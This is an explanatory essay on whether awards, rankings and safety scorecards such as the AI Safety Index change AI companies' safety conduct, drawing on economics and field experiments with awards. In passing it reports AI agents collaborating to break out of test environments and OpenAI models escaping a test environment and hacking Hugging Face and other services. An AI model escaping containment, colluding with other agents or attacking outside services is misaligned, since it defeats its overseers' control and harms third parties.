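# Can Prizes, Rankings and Safety Scorecards Change How AI Companies Behave?

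## What reputational incentives are and how to tell whether they work

A reputational incentive rewards or penalises an organisation by changing what others think of it, without direct payment or legal force. Prizes, league tables, star ratings and published report cards are meant to work this way. They appeal especially to people who want an organisation to behave better but have no power to fine it.

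The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard on which a panel of experts gives A to F grades to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. None of the nine companies graded in July 2026 received better than a C+. Anthropic ranked highest, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says that competition may reward profit over safety, so it publishes comparable grades with the aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

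A C+ carries no fine and blocks no product, so a company can ignore it, dispute it or do what the reviewers recommend. The reviewers asked Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to publish a full safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They asked OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model inside the company before staff use it widely, and Anthropic to restore a weakened commitment to pause development. Some of these requests are much harder to meet than others. Z.ai could comply by publishing a document, while Anthropic might one day have to stop work on a product that its rivals were still building. Mistral disputed its grade, complaining that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

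### Awards, ratings, rankings, scorecards and certificates

An award is an honour given to a selected winner, with or without money, such as Salesperson of the Year. Gallus, Campbell and Gneezy (2025), in *Awards*, add that an award has stated criteria, an audience and an explicit line between those who receive it and those who do not. This excludes private thank-you notes and also performance bonuses, which companies sometimes call awards. The distinction is sometimes unclear, as some fellowships recognise merit and others only provide money.

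A rating grades each organisation against a fixed standard, so all of them could in principle earn the top mark, as restaurants can with hygiene scores. A ranking orders organisations against each other, as in a football league table, so one can rise only if another falls. On Think Tanks' *Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* points out that any number of universities or think tanks can perform well, yet a ranking presents good reputation as scarce and makes them compete for it.

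A scorecard is a published table of ratings on several criteria, like a school report. The AI Safety Index is a scorecard whose reviewers grade companies against absolute standards, but readers still sort the grades into a ranking. The Future of Life Institute does too, reporting in its summary that Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth. Meta's grade went from D to D+ over the same period, so the ranking makes its progress sound greater than the grade does.

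A certificate is a statement by an assessor that an organisation meets a written standard. *Conformity assessment*, from the international standards body ISO, adds that the assessor must be independent and must put the assurance in writing. Many firms display a certificate for ISO 9001, the body's standard for managing quality. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* warns that the standard sets requirements for a firm's management system and not for its products, so the certificate covers less than customers may suppose. Similarly, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

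### Who is watching

Grades and prizes affect a reputation only if people hear of them and care. They are most informative when the audience cannot judge for itself. Gallus and colleagues illustrate this with the Légion d'honneur. One explanation for why Napoleon created it is that mass armies had made individual bravery harder to see, so a medal gave people information they lacked. Safety work at an AI company is at least as hard to see, since most of it happens in private and few outsiders could evaluate it even if they had access.

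The audiences for an AI company's grade have different kinds of leverage. Customers can buy from someone else, and eWeek presented the July grades to business readers as a question about how their suppliers are governed. Investors may see a poor grade as a warning of lawsuits or scandal. Recruits can choose another employer, and current staff can leave or speak out. Journalists seldom have leverage of their own, but they tell the other audiences about the grade. Regulators can use it to decide which companies to examine first.

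Staff may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that this followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of test environments. The article mentions no grade, but it shows the kind of people whose opinion a grade would have to change.

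Rival companies are also an audience for ratings. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, a study of environmental ratings, notes that most research looks at how a rating informs consumers or investors about the rated firm. It hypothesizes that a firm responds more when more of its peers have ratings, and that even unrated firms may change their behavior.

### Four levels of response

A frontier AI company is one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and counts a developer of such models as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

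The safety behaviour of such a company includes testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The company also guards against theft of its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. It watches for models evading its control, lets outsiders run tests, reports incidents and decides when a model is fit to release. Reputational pressure could change what the company discloses about this work, what its written policies promise, what it does in practice, or which costly decisions it takes.

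Disclosure is the easiest change for a company to make. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 index filled in the institute's survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there had been little or no interest in the survey at first, that it was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that the answers show "that they care". Tegmark has a stake in the index, and filling in a questionnaire takes little more than staff time. Still, the answers gave outsiders new information, and their link to the rater is obvious.

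Written policy is harder to interpret. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller safety frameworks, but that the first four had also weakened or dropped one of their most demanding promises, to pause unilaterally if their models came near certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that the new frameworks arrived as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the models it covers by reference to California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company that publishes and updates its framework may therefore simply be obeying the law.

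Practice means what a company's staff do, and a promise is poor evidence of it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on whether they had kept public pledges. Scale AI, which sells data and AI tools, got no point for reporting safety evaluations because the paper found no evidence that it had evaluated its own product, Donovan, as it had other developers' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives an example of practice that did change. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. That change came from government testers with access to the models, not from a published grade.

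A costly safety decision is one in which a company gives up revenue, speed or a contract for safety. OpenAI made one in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Early evidence then suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that only some training stopped and that smaller runs continued.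 The decision was still a real sacrifice, and OpenAI attributed it to an incident and a test result, not to a scorecard.

The same caution applies to delayed releases. OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. This delay does not count as a sign of reputational pressure, because the US government had asked for the restriction so that it could assess the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

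### Selection and luck

If companies that have won safety prizes behave better than companies that haven't, the prizes may have improved their behavior, or the juries may have picked companies that were already behaving better. Researchers call the second possibility selection.

A prize can seem to improve companies' behavior when it only picks out those that were already doing better. Suppose each company gets a score from 0 to 100 for the share of its planned safety tests that it finishes before releasing a model. A jury gives prizes to the companies with the best records, which average 80, while the others average 50. A year later, the winners average 82 and the others 52. The gap was 30 points both before and after the prizes, so it is not evidence that the prizes worked, but someone who saw only the second year's scores could wrongly credit the prizes for it.

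Another trap is that poor grades can appear to work when they have no effect. Suppose all companies are equally careful and luck alone moves their scores, to 40 in a bad year and 60 in a good one, with even odds. A rater publishes an F for every company that scored 40. The next year about half of those companies score 60 and half score 40 again, so the group averages 50. The grades appear to have raised scores by ten points, though no company changed anything. This is mean reversion, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed. It can also make a useful prize look harmful, because companies that won for a lucky 60 will slip back towards 50 on average.

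The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unrated group from the change in the rated group over the same period. For the poor grades, suppose the rater covers only one country, and low scorers there rise from 40 to 54 while low scorers in an unrated country rise from 40 to 50.

| Invented group | Before | After | Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
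| Prize winners | 80 | 82 | +2 | |
| Companies without a prize | 50 | 52 | +2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Low scorers with a published F | 40 | 54 | +14 | |
| Low scorers without a grade | 40 | 50 | +10 | 14 − 10 = 4 |

The subtraction removes the winners' head start because a constant advantage doesn't affect the change in scores. It removes the luck only because both groups of low scorers began at 40 and could be expected to rebound by the same amount. If the researcher had compared the failing companies with all the companies in the unrated country, which average 50 in both years, the estimate would have been 14, and ten of those points would have been luck. With several years of earlier scores, a researcher can tell whether a 40 was a company's normal result or a bad year.

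The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating, which no one can check directly. The assumption fails if a new law applies only to the rated companies. It also fails if there is the spillover that *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* proposes, in which unrated companies improve because their rated peers did. The subtraction then removes part of the real effect, and the estimate comes out too low.

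Comparing graded and ungraded companies is most convincing when companies get grades for reasons unrelated to how they behave. A natural experiment uses an outside event that exposes only some organisations to a rating, such as a rule that extends ratings to every firm with more than 500 employees. Firms with 490 and 510 employees are similar, but only those with 510 get a grade.

Both methods work poorly for frontier AI companies. There are few of them, the best-known already have grades, and a company too small to be graded is a poor comparison for Google DeepMind. Other pressures also affect the same companies at the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so if a company hires one this winter, researchers will learn almost nothing from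 it about the effect of grades.

An unchanged grade is also hard to interpret. The best score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was 2.64, and a year later it was 2.66, both a C+. The index may have had no influence on the leading company, or it may have helped to hold up standards that competition was pushing down. To tell which, we would need to compare the leading company with similar companies that nobody had graded.

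## Why recognition might change a company's conduct, and why it might not

A company's managers may respond to a grade because someone has acted on it, or only because they expect someone to. Researchers have explained this process most fully for governments, which outside organizations often grade but can rarely force to change.

In *Politics by Number*, the political scientists Kelley and Simmons studied an annual American report that grades countries on how they fight human trafficking. They describe three ways a bad grade can put pressure on a government. It can rouse campaigners and businesses at home, embarrass the officials in charge of the policy, or lead foreign investors and governments to apply pressure. The rater needs credibility for this, but not money or force. They point out that an index of national competitiveness carries a different weight if the Swiss produce it than if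 the Russians do.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) applies this account to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. The index did prompt governments to change those rules. A minister who sees a bad rank knows that investors, voters and other governments have seen it too, and may start reforms before any of them react. A ranking can therefore work even if no investor moves any money, as long as the minister fears that one might.

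### Who has to react

Companies answer to customers, investors and staff instead of voters. A grade will change an AI supplier's conduct only if its customers trust the grade, have a comparable product to switch to and would lose something by staying. The last condition is hard to meet for safety because the harm often falls on other people. If a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, and the company's other customers may bear none. Investors will care only if they expect some of that harm to come back to the company. Evidence about investors is also easy to misread. Doshi and colleagues note that highly ranked countries attract more investment, but that the cause may be their good business climate and not their rank.

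Recruits and staff have leverage when their skills are scarce, they care about safety and a better employer wants them. If every possible employer has a C, the grades give them little reason to prefer one. Current staff often know more about their company's safety than an outside panel does, so a grade may not be news to them, but it can still help them win an argument. Doshi and colleagues describe leaders using an outside ranking to overcome officials and monopolies that resisted reform, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, copied the World Bank's method inside India to put pressure on bureaucrats there. A head of safety could use a poor grade in the same way when asking for a larger budget, but this would work only if someone with authority already wanted the change.

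Regulators and public funders can attach consequences to a grade that the rater could not impose. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, judges countries on 17 indicators that other organisations produce and helps only those scoring above the median, according to Kelley and Simmons. For this to work on companies, a regulator must have the legal power to act and enough confidence in the rater's evidence to defend its decision. The company is then responding partly to the threat of a fine or a lost contract, so a researcher who credited the grade alone would overestimate its likely effect in a country with no such regulator.

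Managers may also respond out of pride. In 2006 King Abdullah announced that he wanted Saudi Arabia to rank in the top ten on the Bank's index in 2010, a target that only makes sense as a matter of status. Gallus and colleagues divide the value of an award into its tangible worth, what it shows other people about the winner, and what it leads winners to believe about themselves. A manager whose company wins a safety award may come to think of safety as part of the job and act accordingly. Pride works only if managers respect the rater, and shame works best when a particular person is responsible for the result. Regular grading also helps. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, argue that repeated comparison is the most important source of such rankings' influence. A good grade can also make its holder anxious to keep it.

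New raters start with little status. Gallus and colleagues suggest that a large cash prize can make up for this, as the money probably did for the early Nobel Prizes, though no one has tested the idea. Doing this for AI companies would be expensive, since a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice $100,000. Nearly all the value of a prize that size would have to come from its effect on people's opinions.

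Peers may copy a company that wins praise, if they can see what it did and can afford to do the same. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* shows that the effect of recognition also depends on how common the behaviour already is. A rare good deed brings honour, which fades as others imitate it, but once nearly everyone does it, abstaining brings a stigma that grows with each newcomer. An AI developer that alone lets outsiders test its models gains a distinction, but if eight of nine developers allow it, the ninth is under pressure to explain why it doesn't. A scheme that spreads a practice from one developer to five may therefore have done the hardest part.

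### How praise can backfire

Recognition can weaken the motives that it rewards. Bénabou and Tirole model a person deciding how much of a good deed to do. In simplified notation, someone who does an amount *a* gains

(*c* + *m* × *y*) × *a* − *C(a)* + *x* × [*p* × E(*c*) − *q* × E(*m*)]

Here *c* is how much the person cares about the cause, *m* is how much they care about money, *y* is the payment per unit and *C(a)* is the cost of doing the deed. The part in square brackets is reputation, where E(*c*) and E(*m*) are observers' best guesses about the person's generosity and greed, *p* and *q* are how much the person cares about each guess, and *x* is how visible the deed is. Raising the payment makes the deed more profitable, but it also lowers E(*c*) and raises E(*m*), because observers can no longer tell who is acting out of concern.

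Suppose ten people give blood for free because they care, and a payment then attracts thirty more who want the money. Anyone who meets a donor should now think there is a one in four chance that the donor cares, so some of the original ten may stop giving. If the payment is big enough to make people doubt donors' motives but too small to attract many new donors, total donations fall. Economists call this crowding out.

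Praise, like payment, can weaken people's motivation to do good. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, more visibility generally encourages good deeds, but when people differ in how much they care about their image, observers suspect that a public good deed was done for show. A safety award that helps a company win contracts likewise gives outsiders a reason to treat its safety work as marketing. Engineers and researchers who would have done the work anyway are the most likely to lose heart, since they, not the company, have the inner motivation to lose. Theory cannot settle how often this happens. Bénabou and Tirole cite schoolchildren who collected less for charity when offered performance pay, but also many workplaces where pay incentives worked.

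Gallus and colleagues argue that an award can also lead recipients to conclude that they have already done more than anyone expects, and so to put their effort elsewhere. The risk is greatest for work that impresses nobody and that the recipient did not much enjoy before the award, which describes a lot of compliance work.

Other companies may not want the attention. Rivals can use awards to identify staff worth hiring, and some organisations ask employees to keep their awards quiet. Gallus and colleagues found no research on this practice. Journalists can also hold a company to the standard it was praised for. After an accident, a company with a safety award on its website would look worse than a rival that had never claimed to be careful, so a company that expects accidents has a reason to decline the award.

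The best-regarded organisations are secure enough to leave a ranking altogether. Hamann and Ringel (2023), in *University rankings and their critics*, describe how prestigious American law and medical schools withdrew from the U.S. News & World Report rankings, even though applicants, alumni and policymakers judge schools by their rank. The rankings also gain prestige from the elite schools that take part. A rater in that position loses more when a top school leaves than when a weak one does, so it has a reason to keep the top schools content.

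### When the rater sees only part of the work

Even a company that badly wants a good grade may become less safe by pursuing it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills in the test, but they might spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test does not measure.

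They prove an extreme version of this for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and the job is worthless without some care. They assume that builders will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and do not mind how they divide it between speed and care. Under a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide the work as the owner wants. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder takes no care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, which may explain why homeowners seldom offer one even though they hate delays.

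An AI company has reasons of its own to be careful, since accidents are costly, so its unmeasured work should shrink more gradually. Suppose it has 100 units of effort a year to divide between documents that the rater reads, such as policies and test reports, and safeguards that the rater cannot see, such as defences against theft of its models. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each task has diminishing returns, so four times the effort achieves twice as much. Total safety is

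2 × √documents + 4 × √safeguards

Documents add something because outsiders can find mistakes in them. Assume that the company ignores this benefit when no one grades it, and that a rating with weight *w* leads it to maximise

*w* × √documents + 4 × √safeguards

The company will shift effort between the two tasks until the last unit of effort is worth the same to it in both. This happens when √documents ÷ √safeguards equals *w* ÷ 4. If the weight *w* is 8, the ratio is 2, so the company puts four times as much effort into documents as into safeguards.

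| Weight of the rating (invented) | Effort on documents | Effort on safeguards | Rater's score out of 100 | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 45 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 42.4 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 35.8 |
| 12 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 31.6 |

The rater's score here is ten times the square root of the company's effort on documents. A light rating improves safety because it gets the company to do useful work that it had neglected. Beyond a weight of 2, the score keeps rising while safety falls, and at a weight of 8 the company is less safe than it was with no rating. Anyone who saw only the score would think the company's performance had nearly doubled between those two weights.

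The rater could fix this by having less influence on the company, though that would be an odd goal for a rater. It could also find a way to inspect safeguards. If the rating gave safeguards a weight of 12 alongside the documents' 8, the company would return to the best split, 20 and 80. The rating might also lead the company to put more effort into safety overall, but at a weight of 8 the company would need 125 units of effort just to regain its pre-rating safety level of 40.

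The model's prediction may be too pessimistic if doing one task makes the other easier. A company cannot honestly publish a test report without running the test, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding a measured task is more worthwhile when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. They also recommend giving measured and unmeasured work to different people, so that rewarding one does not draw attention from the other. A company could hire a separate team for documentation, although the two teams would still compete for the same budget.

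### Why a grade can buy a document but not a month

Cost limits what a rating can achieve even when it measures the right things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better grade is worth $15 million to a company, with $10 million in profit from customers it would otherwise lose and $5 million from easier hiring. Publishing a missing test report costs $1 million in staff and legal time, while delaying a new model by a month costs $120 million in lost profit. If either step would earn the better grade, the company gains $14 million by publishing the report but loses $105 million by delaying the model. The grade would have to be worth eight times as much to cover the cost of the delay.

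The company would also have other reasons to delay. If an extra month of testing cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would save the company $100 million on average. The grade would bring the benefit to $115 million, still $5 million less than the delay would cost. If the month cut the chance by 1.1 points, the saving would be $110 million, and adding the grade would make the delay worthwhile. A small reputational reward can therefore produce a delay, but only when the company was already close to choosing one.

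How much a company loses by delaying also depends on its rivals. If it waits alone, it may lose customers for good, but it loses much less if its rivals wait too. A company that would not stop for a month to get a good grade might do so if several companies had agreed to stop together.

### First prize, pass mark or improvement award

The design of the reward determines which companies have a reason to try for it. Suppose four companies have safety scores of 88, 82, 60 and 30, and each can gain at most ten points in a year.

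| Invented score | A single first prize | A pass mark of 65 | An award for gaining ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Strong incentive | None, already passes | Weak, few easy gains left |
| 82 | Strong incentive | None, already passes | Weak, few easy gains left |
| 60 | None, cannot win | Strong incentive | Strong incentive |
| 30 | None, cannot win | None, cannot reach it | Strong incentive |

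A first prize motivates the top two companies because they are close together. If the second were far behind, the leader could win without improving, and nobody else would have a reason to try. The prize also has to go to someone, so the winner may only be the least dangerous company. And a company competing for first place hurts its own chances by sharing a useful safety technique with its rivals, which is a serious drawback if the aim is for all of them to be safe.

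A pass mark lets companies help each other without hurting their own chances of an award, and no award has to be given if no company deserves one. But it gives companies no reason to exceed it, and those well above it could let their work slip. Several levels, such as bronze, silver and gold, would give more companies a target within reach. How much a pass is worth depends on how hard it is to get. Gallus and colleagues expect awards to lose value as more people receive them, though sharing one with admired winners may make up for some of that.

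Only the improvement award gives a low-scoring company, such as one with 30 points, a realistic chance of winning. But it also rewards companies whose scores rise simply because the previous year's were unluckily low. A company that knows the award is coming can delay safety work until after the first measurement, or spread its improvements over several years to win repeatedly. Measuring improvement against an average of several earlier years would reduce the effects of both luck and gaming, but a new rating scheme has no earlier years to average.

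There is little evidence on whether awards for beating others work better than awards for meeting a fixed standard. Gallus and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, of which 22 looked at the first kind and 11 at the second, but none had tested how the choice between them changes the effect.

### What to look for in the evidence

If these arguments are right, we should expect organisations to respond to ratings by disclosing more well before they make expensive changes. They should rarely give up much revenue for a grade alone. The exceptions should be cases where a regulator, funder or large customer has attached money to the grade, or where the organisation was already close to making the change. Ratings should also have more effect when the same rater repeats them every year.

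If the multitask problem applies, scores should improve faster than anything the rater does not measure. Researchers can check this where independent records exist, such as records of hospital deaths or workplace injuries. If scores rise but deaths or injuries do not fall, that suggests organisations have moved effort towards the measured work, although the score may also have been a poor measure from the start.

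A first prize should change the behaviour of the near-winners as well as the winner, and much of that change should happen while the contest is still open. A pass mark should instead produce a cluster of organisations scoring just above it.

Crowding out is easiest to detect among people who were already doing the work before the reward began. If it occurs, they should do less of the work once the reward starts, and if the reward has damaged their own motivation, they should still be doing less after it ends.

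## Experiments on awards given to individuals

Picking winners by lottery is the surest way to learn whether an award changes behaviour, because the winners and everyone else should then be alike, on average, before the award. Juries dislike lotteries because their job is to find the best candidate, but researchers have run them among volunteers, temporary workers, students and bank staff. Some of the awards worked well and others did harm.

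### Awards that increased effort

Many new Wikipedia editors leave soon after their first edits. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports an experiment on whether recognition would keep them. Gallus set up a monthly award on the German-language site and ran it for eleven rounds. With the help of respected editors, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed, which left about 370 newcomers a month. Of these, 150 were chosen at random to receive a digital badge on their discussion page and a place on a public list of winners. The award carried no money and could hardly help anyone's career, because most editors use pseudonyms. The winners did not know they had been chosen by lottery, and the other newcomers had probably never heard of the award.

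In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 winners made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers in the control group. Some of those edits were thank-you notes, but the gap was still five points after Gallus excluded the award's page and the editors' own pages. Winners also did more of the dull work behind the scenes, including joining discussions with other editors, which 19% of winners did against 13% of the control group. Gallus takes this as a sign that winners had begun to feel like members of the community. Only 5.8% of winners copied the award to their profile page, so few seem to have wanted it for show.

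The gap was about three points in each of the second, third and fourth quarters after the award, and in the fifth it was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the later effect may come from two higher awards that a jury gave to some of the winners during the first six months.

Gallus also warns against relying too heavily on one surprising experiment. Suppose only five in every hundred ideas of this kind are true. An experiment this large would confirm nearly all five, but the usual statistical test would also pass about five of the 95 false ones, so a positive result would be right only about half the time. If 20 in a hundred were true, it would be right 83% of the time. A few successful independent replications would make the result much more certain.

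Recognition can also make paid workers faster. For *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students to work on a database for an international non-governmental organisation and offered some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. The offer raised performance by about 12% on average. The students knew about the card from the start, so the gain came from trying to win it, whereas the Wikipedia experiment measured how people behaved after they had won.

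Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2013), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, used a similar card but did not announce it beforehand. They hired 363 people, mostly students, to spend three hours typing survey answers into a database at a German research institute. Everyone received a flat €25 in advance and knew the job was a one-off. Participants worked in rooms of up to eight. After two hours a research assistant entered and, in randomly chosen rooms, handed out thank-you cards signed by the institute's president. Depending on the room, the cards went to everyone, the three best workers or only the best one.

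Giving cards to the best three people in a room raised the room's output of correct entries by 7.2% over the last hour, compared with rooms that got no cards. Giving cards to everyone or to only one person seemed to help less, but the analysis covered 340 people, too few to be sure that the three versions differed.

Most of the gain came from workers who did not get a card. In rooms with three cards, these workers improved by 11.2%, while the winners' improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Slow workers might have sped up anyway through mean reversion, so the researchers adjusted for each person's speed and rank in the first two hours. They conclude that the slower workers had learned that they were below the norm and wanted to catch up. Error rates did not rise. The experiment does not show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

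A more recent experiment rewarded helping colleagues, which is much harder to count than typing. Castro, Ho and Mickeler (2026), in *Making Help Visible*, worked with a large Ugandan bank where about 60% of loan officers' salary depends on the loans they personally issue, so helping a colleague takes time and earns them nothing. Loan officers in 78 branches named the colleagues who helped them most, and supervisors added their own ratings. In a random half of the branches, the most helpful fifth of the staff then received a framed certificate, signed by the chief executive, at a branch meeting. Staff did not expect the first round of awards.

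Two months later the bank invited all the officers to spend ten minutes writing advice for struggling colleagues. About 52% agreed in branches with the award, compared with 43% in branches without it. Six months after the award, staff in the award branches were 25% more likely to volunteer for an hour-long meeting with a consultant and 12% more likely to volunteer as mentors. Winners and non-winners responded about equally.

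The researchers also randomly varied what the officers believed about who might learn that they had offered to write advice.

| Who might learn of the offer | Volunteers in branches without the award | Volunteers in branches with the award |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 43% | 44% |
| Colleagues in the branch | 44% | 51% |
| Head office | 43% | 56% |

The award made it more valuable to be seen helping, especially when managers might be watching, but it did not make people more generous in private. Staff in the award branches also reported finding it harder to refuse a colleague's request. Volunteering is only a promise to help, but junior officers, who depend most on advice, later issued more loans, in some months nearly twice as many. The winners' own lending did not fall. Because there were only about 40 juniors, the bank's total lending rose by only about 1%.

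Castro and colleagues repeated the award at a second financial company, with 204 staff in 30 branches. Volunteering rose by 5.7 percentage points from a base of 43%, a smaller gain than at the first bank. However, their estimates imply that winners were about 36 points less likely to volunteer than equally well-rated staff in branches without the award. This difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 15 winners in each round, and the main experiment found no such drop.

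### Awards that reduced it

Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021), in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, ran a much larger trial with 15,329 students in grades 6 to 12 across 14 Californian school districts. Each student had gone at least one month in autumn 2015 without an absence. In January 2016, a third of them received a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February. Another third received an unexpected certificate for a perfect month they had already had. The rest received nothing. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction that the awards would improve attendance.

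The offer made no difference on average. In February 62.4% of the students who received it had perfect attendance, compared with 62.6% of the control group. The surprise certificate increased absences by about 8% relative to the control group. That is only one extra absence for every 17 students, but the best programmes for improving attendance reduce absences by only 6 to 15%. In March the effect of the surprise certificate faded, and the students who had been eligible for the February award began to miss about 9% more school than the control group.

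When the researchers surveyed 307 educators, only 2% of the teachers and 2% of the district leaders correctly predicted that a surprise certificate would lead students to attend less often.

To find out why the surprise certificate lowered attendance, Robinson and colleagues asked 311 young adults to imagine being a student who had received one of the letters, or none. Of those who imagined getting the surprise certificate, 93% assumed they had missed less school than their classmates, compared with 65% of those who imagined the offer and 38% of those who imagined no letter. They also thought the school had expected less of them. A student who believes this may feel entitled to a day off. This explanation rests on adults imagining themselves at school, but it fits a pattern in the trial, where the surprise certificate did the most harm among students with poor marks, who had the least reason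 to expect praise. The researchers had marks for only 42% of the students, and looked for this pattern after seeing the main result.

*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) studied an attendance award at one of a company's five industrial laundries. Managers publicly praised everyone who went a month without an unexcused absence or a late arrival, and entered them in a draw for a $75 gift card (Roberto, 2013, *The dark side of employee awards*). Workers who had often been late became more punctual, but only while they could still win. Workers also became more likely to call in sick instead of coming in late, according to *Employee reward scheme reduces productivity?* (2013), a blog post on the research.

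The workers who had been punctual all along reacted worst. They were late more often in periods when they were ineligible for the award, and those with above-average attendance before the scheme became 8% less efficient at the laundry work, which the award did not cover. A shift of effort from laundry to punctuality cannot easily explain the drop in efficiency, because arriving on time does not reduce the time available for washing sheets. Gubler and colleagues think these workers felt it was unfair for others to win a prize for something they had always done without one.

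The laundry was not chosen at random, so a new supervisor or a change in workload there might explain some of the results. In the *Online Appendix for "Motivational Spillovers from Awards"*, the researchers repeated their attendance analysis 50 times on randomly chosen groups of workers, as if those groups had had the award, and found average effects close to zero. Their method is therefore unlikely to find effects where there are none, but this test cannot rule out that some other event at that one plant affected the results.

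### Why some awards worked and others did not

Surprise does not explain the difference, because the Wikipedia editors and the Californian students both received unexpected awards for something they had already done, yet reacted in opposite ways. Announced awards have mixed results too. Kosfeld and Neckermann's students worked harder for a card, and Robinson and colleagues cite an experiment with 302 students in which those offered a certificate attended 42.5% more hours of tutoring than the control group. In their own trial, the offer seemed to matter only to the youngest students, with sixth-graders missing 0.12 fewer days in February. Announcing an award gives people a target, which helps only if they want the prize, and it also lets them see which rule they could game.

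The recipients' beliefs about normal behaviour seem to matter more. School attendance is compulsory, and a certificate for it made attending every day look exceptional, although 88% of the students who otherwise qualified for the trial had managed a perfect month that autumn. Editing Wikipedia is voluntary, so an award can't make editors feel they have done their duty. Feeling exceptional seems to have done them no harm, even though their award also looked rarer than it was. About two in five of the screened newcomers won it, but the message to winners mentioned more than 4,000 potential candidates.

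The wish to be normal could also explain why Bradler and colleagues' slower typists sped up after learning that others were doing better. The same wish would lead people at the top to slow down. The students with surprise certificates did slow down, but the best typists didn't, perhaps because they also wanted to give the institute something in return for the card.

Learning that others are better can be discouraging when more is at stake than a three-hour job. *Awards Unbundled* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2013) reports an experiment in a national training programme for health workers in Zambia. Recognition from the employer and visibility to others raised the trainees' performance, while comparison with other trainees lowered it, especially among the weakest. The researchers suggest that weak trainees put in less effort to avoid finding out how they ranked. A very exclusive award may therefore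 discourage the people who most need to improve. Managers at the Ugandan bank chose to give its certificate to one in five as a compromise between making it scarce and making it attainable.

An exact rule suits a task like typing, where correct entries per minute measures nearly everything the employer wants. In the laundry, attendance was only part of the job, and workers soon learned to meet the rule without being reliable. The Ugandan certificate depended on the votes of colleagues, who see much more than a timesheet records, although favours and friendships can influence votes. To guard against this, supervisors' ratings made up a third of the score, but unlike the colleagues' votes, they did not predict who would volunteer.

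An award can also improve work that it does not cover. Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2009), in *What is an Award Worth?*, followed 155 agents at a bank's call centre, where managers gave an award for things like covering for colleagues and suggesting improvements. After winning, agents did better on their ordinary calls than comparable colleagues who had not won. The comparison assumes that volunteering is unrelated to call performance, so it would mislead if some agents were becoming keener on the whole job. Still, the result is the opposite of what happened in the laundry, perhaps because the award was for work beyond people's normal duties.

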